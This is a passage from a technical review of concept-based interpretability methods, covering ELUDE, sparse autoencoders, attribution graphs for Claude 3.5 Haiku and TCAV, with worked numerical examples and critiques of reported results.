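Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using 112 attributes from the ADE20k part of Broden. They first grouped its 365 scenes into indoor and outdoor. Six attributes reproduced 95.7% of the decisions, compared with an upper bound of 97.7% from a retrained last layer. The weights towards "outdoor" were +2.14 for sky, +1.44 for tree and +0.87 for building, against −1.59 for floor, −1.32 for wall and −0.61 for ceiling. These weights are sensible, but yes-or-no labels ignore how much of the image an attribute fills, so a strip of sky counts as much as a whole horizon. A room with a floor, walls, a ceiling and a window onto sky and a tree therefore gets +0.06 before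 the constant is added, which leans slightly towards outdoor.

With 16 groups of scenes, the attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the network's decisions, against a ceiling of 78.0%. They recovered 99.0% of its "home or hotel" decisions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven of the 16 groups. ADE20k has many pictures of homes, and Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report how often one would match the network by always answering "home or hotel". The 46.2% may therefore overstate how well the attributes explain the network's decisions.

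Adding four unnamed features raised the match above 70%, and eight raised it above 75%. Some of these features were easy to interpret because the photographs that activated them most showed castle-like buildings, shop windows or golf courses. Someone could label these and add them to the list. The unnamed part also depended less on the labelled objects than the whole network did. Its heatmaps overlapped with them by 6.5% on average, compared with 8.8% for the whole network.

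Needing eight features is a modest result, because a linear layer with 16 outputs never needs more than 16. Sixteen unnamed features could therefore reach the ceiling without any attributes. The full set of 365 scenes is a better test. On that set, the match passed 65% with 32 unnamed features and 70% with 64.

For the full set, Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared their attributes with those from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, using the same 660 candidates. They picked six scenes at random and listed the six most important attributes according to each method. Three of the scenes show the range:

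| Scene | Interpretable Basis Decomposition | ELUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor movie theatre | silver screen, stage, television stand, barrels, TV monitor, seat | silver screen, microphone, stage, seat, windowpane, curtain |
| Jail cell | cage, toilet, grille door, vent, ticket window, water tank | grille door, bar, painting, sink, bed, sky |
| Embassy | streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque, slats | building, stairway, box, board, hedge, floor |

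They conclude that the important attributes tend to agree, but the lists share only 8 of 36 entries across all six scenes. Some of the difference comes from negative weights, which only ELUDE allows, but two reasonable methods can also give noticeably different reasons for the same class.

### Birds, and a misquoted figure

An explanation built from 112 attributes, such as bill shape and throat colour, reproduced only 26.6% of an ordinary ResNet18's decisions on photographs of 200 bird species. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tried a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a score for each attribute and then computes the species from those scores alone. The explanation reproduced just 29.4% of this network's decisions, although the attributes should explain it almost perfectly. On average, the explanation and the network's own weights shared only two of their ten most important attributes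 for a species.

This is probably because the bottleneck's scores are continuous and carry more information than the yes-or-no labels with the same names. Its designers had already found that rounding the scores to yes or no made the classifier much worse. The linear model also had only about 17 training photographs per species. The bottleneck network could use only the units trained to detect the named concepts, so a low percentage does not mean that a network doesn't use those concepts. The two networks differed more in the unnamed part. Eight extra features brought the match above 80% for the bottleneck model, while the ordinary network needed 32.

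In a footnote, *ELUDE* defends the 78.0% ceiling by saying that Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains only 65.9% of a network. But 65.9% was originally reported as the residual, so the explained share would be 34.1%. That share isn't comparable to the 78.0% either, because it is based on the size of the residual, while 78.0% is the percentage of decisions that match.

### Networks built with a residual

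Several recent networks have an unnamed part by design, so researchers can study how large that part needs to be. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how often a prediction stays the same when the unnamed features no longer depend on the input. Networks trained only for accuracy relied heavily on these features, even on a task that the named concepts were enough to solve.

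One of their examples is "young" in CelebA. A linear layer computed the score from named attributes and unnamed features, and many of the largest weights went to the unnamed ones. After retraining with a penalty for relying on unnamed features, the large weights moved to attributes such as "grey hair". Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, so the unnamed features had mostly duplicated information in the attributes. This supports fitting the named part first, as Ramaswamy and colleagues do.

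Debot and Marra also show that a residual can arise even when no concept is missing. Suppose a class applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express this, but unnamed features can represent "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Adding combinations of existing concepts would shrink this residual, but labelling more concepts would not.

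Missing concepts do matter, however. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an unnamed pathway improved accuracy most when the concept list was incomplete, and only slightly when it was complete. On an animal dataset with part of the concept list missing, networks with this pathway even beat a linear classifier given the correct concept labels.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three-part sum to a language model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, a module splits the activations into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, so the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of their contributions. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark results of open models trained with 2 to 16 times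 as much computing power. In smaller versions trained at different scales, the concepts contributed more to the prediction, and the residual less, as computing power increased. The model has to be built this way from the start, so the method does not help to explain an existing one.

### Named concepts without labelled images

Labelling concepts for an existing classifier takes much less effort than it did in 2018. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose 25 concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". They then use CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a text, to estimate where the concepts appear in each picture. They keep these maps fixed and look for one direction per concept, so that the maps and directions together rebuild the classifier's activations. This method splits up the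 activations, whereas the 2018 method split up the class's weights.

For a ResNet50 trained on scenes, the rebuilt activations led to the same class as the originals at a rate of 1.000. This is a much easier test than the one that left a residual of 65.9%, because each set of directions has to rebuild only the images of one class and preserve only the top answer. In a similar experiment with objects, Akash and colleagues dropped CLIP's maps and let the coefficients vary freely. The classes still matched perfectly, but the score for how much removing the top concepts hurt the prediction fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The removal score is therefore more informative than the class match.

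The percentages in their explanations also differ from those for the topiary garden. Each is a concept's share of the rebuilt activations, calculated without the classifier's weights, so a concept that fills the image could rank highly even if the class score hardly depends on it.

### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

CLIP can also act as a classifier. It turns an image into a vector $v$ and each class name into a vector $t_k$, and picks the class with the largest $v^\top t_k$. The class's weight vector is thus the vector for its name, and new classes need no training. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, break this score down with a matrix $A$ that has one column per concept. They multiply both vectors by $A$ to get concept scores for the image, $c_x = vA$, and for the class name, $c_k = t_k A$. The rebuilt score is

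$$\sum_{j} c_{x,j}\, c_{k,j}.$$

In the additive form, a concept's weight is the class name's score on that concept. For example, "red head" contributes a lot to the "cardinal" score if both the photograph and the word "cardinal" score high on "red head".

The columns of $A$ start as CLIP's vectors for the concept phrases. GPT-3 wrote all 4,751 phrases used for ImageNet. These initial vectors classify almost no images correctly, so training adjusts $A$ and leaves CLIP unchanged. One loss keeps each column near its phrase's vector, and another makes the rebuilt scores rank classes as CLIP does.

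Ozdemir and colleagues left a fifth of the classes out of training and tested on all of them. The accuracies below are harmonic means over the two groups of classes, for the version of CLIP based on ResNet50:

| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | Accuracy through concepts | Same answer as CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
| Birds | 47.4% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
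| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

The accuracies are close, but the last column matters more for an explanation. The rebuilt scores give a different answer from CLIP's for a fifth of the photographs in Places365 and more than a quarter of those in the full ImageNet. Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the rebuilt score, but the explanations don't show the difference between that score and CLIP's own.

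There is also reason to doubt that the columns still match their names. After training, the average cosine similarity between a concept's column and the vector for its phrase was 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as evidence that the columns kept their meaning. But before training, the vectors for two different phrases had an average similarity of 0.69, so a typical column is less similar to its own phrase than two different phrases are to each other. This does not prove that the names are wrong, because all the columns may have shifted in a common direction. Checking whether each column is still closer to its own phrase than to the other phrases would settle the question. Some explanations contain strange entries. The list for "cardinal" includes "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

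To test whether the concepts matter, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten largest contributions to the predicted class on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The predicted class changed for 16.9% of the photographs, compared with 1.4% after removing ten random concepts. They interpret the gap as evidence that CLIP uses the concepts causally. However, they subtracted the contributions from the rebuilt score and changed nothing inside CLIP. Removing the ten largest terms from a sum will lower it more than removing ten random ones, whether or not the terms correspond to anything in CLIP.

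The experiment shows that a short list of concepts covers little of the rebuilt score. The prediction stayed the same in 83% of cases after the ten main concepts were removed, and an average image had 490 concepts with a contribution above 0.01. Testing CLIP itself would require removing the concept directions from the image's vector $v$ and recalculating $v^\top t_k$ with the original class names.

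## Using concepts found without labels

Most of the methods described so far start from a list of named concepts. In another approach, a program first searches a layer's activations for directions that recur across many inputs, and a person then names each direction after looking at the inputs that activate it. The explanation is still a sum of contributions, but nobody has to guess beforehand what the network might have learned.

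### Learning a dictionary of directions

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives each dictionary entry $i$ a score $f_i(x)$, which is zero or positive, and its decoder uses the scores to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

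Here $d_i$ is the entry's direction and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the training loss as

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

plus an optional term that brings unused entries back into use. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and $S$ penalises using many entries at once. Some versions instead keep only the $k$ highest scores and set the rest to zero. Without such a constraint, a large dictionary could rebuild the activations perfectly in infinitely many ways. The constraint relies on an assumption that any one input involves only a few of the many things a network can detect.

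If the network computes the target score as $w^\top x$ plus a constant, substituting the rebuilt activations gives the additive form:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top (x - \hat{x}) + \text{constant}.$$

An entry's weight is $w^\top d_i$, and the residual comes from the part of the activations that the dictionary does not rebuild. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "wheel" has the direction (1, 0) and a score of 1.5, "yellow" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 1, and the constants are zero. The rebuilt activations are then (2.1, 0.8). If the true activations are (2.2, 0.8) and the weights for "school bus" are (2, 1), the target score is 5.2. "Wheel" contributes 3, "yellow" contributes 2, and the residual is 0.2.

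The absence of a concept no longer counts as evidence by itself, because a dictionary entry with a score of zero contributes nothing. For example, "no grey hair" cannot be a reason for "attractive" unless the dictionary has an entry for hair that isn't grey.

### A classifier that computes with its concepts

The residual disappears if the later layers never receive it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, place a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and pass on only the rebuilt activations. They use B-cos networks, whose layers have no constant terms and multiply their input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. A chain of such layers is again one matrix times the input, so the class score splits exactly, even if the autoencoder sits many layers before the output:

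$$\hat{y} = \sum_k \sum_p \tilde{W}_{k,p}(U)\, U_{k,p}.$$

$U_{k,p}$ is the score of entry $k$ at position $p$ in the image, and $\tilde{W}_{k,p}(U)$ is its weight, which depends on all the scores. In one photograph, a "yellow" entry in an early layer contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The same formula can also explain one entry through others. For example, an early "curve" entry contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" entry.

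The explanation is exact for the modified network, which differs slightly from the original. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 entries to B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3%.

An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that deleting a concept lowers the score by its contribution, because the deletion changes the other concepts' weights. To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from most to least important on images from 50 ImageNet classes. The score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by contribution than when they ranked them by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance by masking concepts at random. The large dictionary put the Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because it required a much coarser estimate than in earlier work,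 and even that took over 32,000 runs per image.

In the early layers, much of the drop came from a few entries that were active on every image. This autoencoder has no constant term, so these entries probably store the average activations and belong in the constant $b$ rather than among the reasons. The contributions still gave the best ranking when these entries were exempt from deletion.

Existing part labels are a poor check on learned concepts because they leave out things like a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead use DINOv2, a separate image network, to measure how consistent a concept is across images. For each image, they average DINOv2's activations over the places where the concept appears. They then compute the cosine similarity of these averages between images and subtract the result for a concept placed at random. In ResNet-50's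 last block, the mean score was 0.37 for the learned concepts and 0.09 for the network's own units. In a study, all 38 volunteers tended to rate higher-scoring concepts as more interpretable, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. Still, a high score shows only that a concept picks out things that DINOv2 represents similarly.

Because all classes share one dictionary, the method can show why a network confused two of them. When the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", the dictionary entries for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both scores. One other entry contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball".

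### Keeping the original predictions

An ordinary classifier can change its answer when given rebuilt activations. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier method, CRAFT, to rebuild ResNet-34's activations for photographs the network had classified correctly. For the class "train", only 40% of the rebuilt activations still led to the right answer.

CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. It stacks the activations for images of one class into a matrix $A$ and approximates it by $U W^\top$, where $W$ contains the concept directions, $U$ contains each image's scores, and no entry is negative. Bhusal and colleagues add a second term to the objective:

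$$\min_{U,\,W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \,\text{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\, h(U W^\top)\big).$$

The function $h$ turns activations into class probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. With this term, every rebuilt activation in the test above led to the right answer.

The FACE paper compares its method with two earlier ones, CRAFT and ICE, using 25 concepts per class. The CelebA experiments used a ResNet-34 trained to choose between black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat. The deletion score is higher when removing the top concepts reduces accuracy more.

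| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

On ImageNet, the method that rebuilt the activations most accurately was the worst at preserving the predictions, which supports adding the second term. FACE minimises the divergence directly, so its low divergence is unsurprising. The deletion score is better evidence, but it doesn't closely track the divergence. Compared with CRAFT, FACE barely reduced the divergence on ImageNet but raised the deletion score a lot. On CelebA, it cut the divergence by four fifths but raised the deletion score only slightly. Bhusal and colleagues suggest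 that a network choosing between four classes may need few features, so removing concepts disturbs it less.

They also prove that a small divergence limits how much the probabilities can change. But at the average divergence on ImageNet, the limit allows about a third of the probability to move between classes (assuming natural logarithms). On CelebA, it allows about a tenth.

CRAFT's main concept for "grey hair" was the hair, ICE's was the forehead, and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. This is plausible, since an older face is good evidence of grey hair when the alternatives are black hair, blond hair and a hat. But better average scores don't prove that FACE's explanation of this class is correct. A more direct test would be to change the hair colour in the photographs without changing the face. Bhusal and colleagues also did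 not test whether people find the new concepts easier or harder to understand.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

In a language model, a concept just before the output may do little more than restate it. For example, the answer "Austin" comes partly from an entry for saying "Austin", so a useful explanation must also explain that entry. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which apply the additive form at every step.

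A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process it at each word. Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a dictionary and a loss that combines reconstruction with sparsity, but it predicts the blocks' outputs from their inputs. Each dictionary entry takes its input from the activations at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks.

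For a single prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed at the values from the original model. This makes the input $h_t$ to each entry $t$ an exact sum over earlier entries $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the earlier entry's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight. Each term is one arrow in the graph. A pruning step then removes entries and arrows with little influence on the answer.

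Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After grouping related entries by hand, they found these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates entries about Dallas, which activate entries about Texas.
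2. The word "capital" activates entries about capitals, which activate entries for saying the name of a capital.
3. The Texas entries and the entries for saying a capital together activate entries for saying "Austin", which raise the score of that word.

The graph also contains a shortcut that runs alongside these steps, so the answer does not depend on the Texas step alone.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the entries for saying a capital made the model output words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas entries and activated the California entries from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". Some of the effects on intermediate entries follow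 automatically from how the intervention works, so they rightly put more weight on the changes in the model's output.

### What the substitute model misses

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the transcoder replaces the original blocks without any correction. In an 18-layer model, their largest transcoder, with 10 million entries, predicted the same next word as the original model for 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, because the others were too easy. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was about 21.7% even with 30 million entries.

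The graphs handle these failures by adding error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected model reproduces the original's output perfectly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. The match is therefore not evidence for the explanation. A better measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61.

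The score has not risen much since, although the comparison is between different models and prompts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the training method by giving the transcoder a fixed number of active entries per token and letting it distribute them between layers. On Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, the average replacement score over 100 prompts was 0.617, compared with 0.589 for the older training method. About 27% of the variance in the blocks' outputs remained unexplained, with close to 40% or more unexplained in some middle layers. Ameisen and colleagues found more of the abstract entries in those layers, so the largest gaps may be where an explanation would be most interesting. Doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

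When a prompt used scrambled letters to ask for malware, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed information moving from the correct option to the answer, but not how the model had picked that option. The graphs leave out inactive entries too, although some answers depend on them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has entries for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

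The method has nevertheless spread, helped by open-source tools from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 feed-forward blocks of the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders, without correcting the transcoders' errors. The resulting images are similar to the originals but not identical. Producing a similar image is an easier test than matching the next word, because an image can change in many details and still look much the same.

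### Splitting a learned concept into others

A dictionary's entries can be explained through other concepts. Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 entries for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries' directions. The second dictionary had only 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from about four of them on average. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into more general ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

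This also splits the contributions. If the Einstein direction $d$ is approximately $\sum_j m_j e_j$, where $e_j$ are the more general directions, its contribution $f\,(w^\top d)$ becomes a sum of terms $f\, m_j\,(w^\top e_j)$ plus a new residual. The residual is considerable, because the second dictionary explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The split still preserves much of the meaning. Given descriptions of the general entries, a language model picked the matching original entry out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

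Such combined entries arise partly because of the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that detects three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries represents a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it uses only "blue square". This lowers the penalty even though the combined entry adds no information.

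Smaller dictionaries avoid some of these combinations but miss other concepts. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 had no similar entry. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and recommend choosing the size for the task.

The second dictionary's training also rewards sparsity, so by the same argument its entries should not be treated as the true basic units either. The split describes what the Einstein direction resembles, but does not prove that the network builds it from "scientist" and "German". For instance, the entry for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the last looks more like an association than a part of the concept.

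The size of a concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are available, as with Zhou and colleagues' labelled concepts. A prediction may be explained by "Einstein" using one dictionary and by "scientist" and "famous person" using another, and both explanations can be correct. The problem also arises in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no entry that was active for all of them. They therefore group entries by hand, which is slow and requires deciding which differences matter.

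### Naming the concepts afterwards

A learned dictionary can include concepts that nobody thought to label, such as wrinkles, which CelebA doesn't label, but someone has to work out what its thousands of entries mean. If an entry is given the wrong name, the contributions still add up and deleting the entry has the same effect on the score, so neither check can reveal the mistake.

Ameisen and colleagues found several such mistakes when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Based on ordinary text examples, they had interpreted one entry as meaning that the sum ends in 5. They then plotted its activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other sums that end in 5, such as 2 + 3, do not activate it. They could check every case only because arithmetic has so few, and they expect labels to be less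 reliable for something like refusal, which has many gradations.

Automatic naming has similar problems. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP to name the entries in their volleyball example. The best of three suggestions for each entry was sensible for balls and jerseys, but it was "rugby" for people in sports shirts and "flexible" for limbs. Someone who read only the names might conclude that the network had mistaken basketball for rugby.

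A reasonable way to name an entry is to look at the examples that activate it most, but the entry then needs to be tested like any other detector. This testing still requires labelled examples, but only for the few entries that matter to the explanation.

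## Comparison with concept activation vectors

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a particular concept can test for that without a set of other concepts. The usual method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It can work with as few as 30 example images. TCAV shows whether the concept raises or lowers a class's score but, unlike an additive explanation, not by how much.

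### The procedure

To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The CAV, $v$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.
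4. For each zebra photograph, calculate the sensitivity $S = \nabla \hat{y} \cdot v$, which is how fast the "zebra" score $\hat{y}$ rises as the activations move in the direction of $v$.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive $S$. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat everything with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and check that the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

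A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for nearly all zebras, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the "zebra" score for nearly all of them. The last step is necessary because even a meaningless set of images produces a CAV. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that Kim and colleagues' published code uses a slightly different test, which compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random images. This seems safer, because if even random vectors scored high at some layer, a test against 0.5 could pass meaningless concepts too.

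In the image networks GoogleNet and Inception V3, "striped" was the most important texture for "zebra" whenever the vectors passed the test. "Dotted" also scored high at one layer, but the test rejected it. Kim and colleagues also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that were wrong at different rates. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much it relied on the object itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. All four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs. For cucumbers, they relied on it more when the captions were less reliable.

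### When a concept matters but is absent

The sensitivity measures how much the score would change if the image had slightly more of the concept, while a contribution measures how much the concept adds to the score now. Suppose a layer has one activation for stripes and one for a horse-like body, and the "zebra" score is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. The CAV for "striped" is (1, 0).

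| Photograph | Activations | Sensitivity to stripes | Contribution of stripes | "Zebra" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in daylight | (2, 1) | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Zebra in silhouette | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

TCAV counts both photographs as equally good evidence that stripes matter, even though the silhouette shows no stripes. Stripes contribute nothing to the silhouette's score because a stripe activation of zero means no sign of stripes. A yes-or-no output like those of the face network usually gives an absent concept a negative score, so the missing stripes would count against "zebra".

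The sensitivity can also be zero when the concept does contribute to the score. If the score stopped rising once the stripe activation reached 1, the daylight photograph would have a sensitivity of zero, although removing its stripes would lower the score by 3. Schrouff and colleagues describe a related problem, that a high sensitivity doesn't show whether adding the concept would raise the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Achtibat and colleagues add that sensitivities for single images are often unstable, because the gradients of very deep networks are noisy.

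Heatmap methods face the same choice between sensitivities and contributions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat measuring a concept's importance as a more general form of attribution, the family of methods that includes heatmaps. Schrouff and colleagues take one of these methods, integrated gradients, and apply it to CAVs. They choose a baseline, such as the activations for a black image, and calculate

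$$(a - a')^\top v \times \text{average of } S \text{ between } a' \text{ and } a,$$

where $a$ is the image's activations and $a'$ is the baseline's. The first factor is how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline, and the second works as a weight. The product is therefore an amount for one image, much like a contribution. If the baseline is the same image with some of the concept subtracted from its activations, the result is simply how much the prediction drops. But the amounts for several concepts don't have to add up to the prediction, and they depend on the baseline.

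### Any concept, but one at a time

With TCAV, anyone who collects pictures of wrinkled faces can test whether wrinkles affect the face network's predictions, even though the network has no output for wrinkles. Kim and colleagues used TCAV this way on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm scored relatively high for level 1, the mild form, although doctors associate it with a higher level. The network also often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted wanted these aneurysms to matter less in the network's level 1 predictions.

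Additive explanations can also use newly trained detectors. Yeh and colleagues point out that Interpretable Basis Decomposition finds its concept directions the same way CAVs are found. But the decomposition fits many directions to a class's weights together and reports the remainder, while TCAV tests each vector separately. Ten concepts can all have a TCAV score of 1 and still account for very little of the class score. Related concepts, such as brown and black hair, can also have overlapping CAVs and so share credit for the same effect.

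Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that partly makes up for the missing residual. They train a model to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and measure how much of the network's accuracy above chance remains. A low score suggests that important concepts are missing. A high score is harder to interpret because a flexible enough model can recover a lot from meaningless concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja found using random ones.

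### What a count of signs leaves out

TCAV discards the size of each sensitivity because sensitivities have no natural scale, so a slight effect counts as much as a large one if its sign is consistent. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had nothing to do with the answer, and the network classified every test image correctly. Its sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but colour still passed TCAV's significance test at two of the three layers. When Schrouff and colleagues used the integrated amounts instead, colour was no longer significant.

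TCAV scores can also be unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis may give a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next, only because it used different random images. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. They found the same decrease in experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as $N$ grew. They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is almost zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sensitivity's sign. They recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of random images.

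Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the images between runs. They train one CAV on all of them and replace each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the class, $S_i$ is the sensitivity for image $i$, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity when the CAV's training images vary, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of zero now gives a vote of 0.5. Under their assumptions, each vote is the probability that the concept's true influence on that image is positive.

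This looks like the better solution to the instability, but the score still doesn't measure importance. With more training images, $\tau_i$ shrinks, so even a very small sensitivity eventually gets a vote close to 0 or 1. More data would make a result like the one for coloured bars more certain without making the effect any larger.

### Dropping the linear assumption

A CAV represents a concept by the same direction for every image, which assumes that a linear classifier can detect the concept. Concept Gradient, which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses a nonlinear detector, whose gradient can differ between images. It also divides by the squared length of that gradient, as in the ratio of changes that gives a concept's weight. A CAV's sensitivity divides by the length only once, and Bai and colleagues show with a small example that this difference can reverse the ranking of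 two concepts.

The target score in the example is $0.1x_0 + x_1$, and the two concepts are the inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$. The second concept should therefore have 10 times the weight of the first. A hidden layer stores $h_0 = 0.01x_0$ and $h_1 = x_1$. In terms of this layer, the target is $10h_0 + h_1$, which has gradient $(10, 1)$. The concepts are $100h_0$ and $h_1$.

| Concept | Gradient | Dot product with (10, 1) | Divided by length | Divided by squared length |
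|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | (100, 0) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| $x_1$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the length makes $x_0$ look 10 times as important as $x_1$, but dividing by the squared length gives the correct weights here because each concept depends on a single activation. The choice of divisor would not affect TCAV scores, since dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. However, both concepts would score 1, so the scores would not show the tenfold difference.

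Bai and colleagues then tested the linear assumption on a task with known answers. The concepts were two sine waves, $c_0 = \sin(0.54x_0)$ and $c_1 = \sin(0.92x_1)$, and the target was $0.36c_0 + 0.23c_1$. They trained a small network to compute the target and compared each method's estimates with the true weights, 0.36 and 0.23. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and 0.035 for CAVs at the best of three layers. The typical error was therefore 0.06 for Concept Gradient and 0.19 for CAVs, which is nearly as large as the smaller weight.

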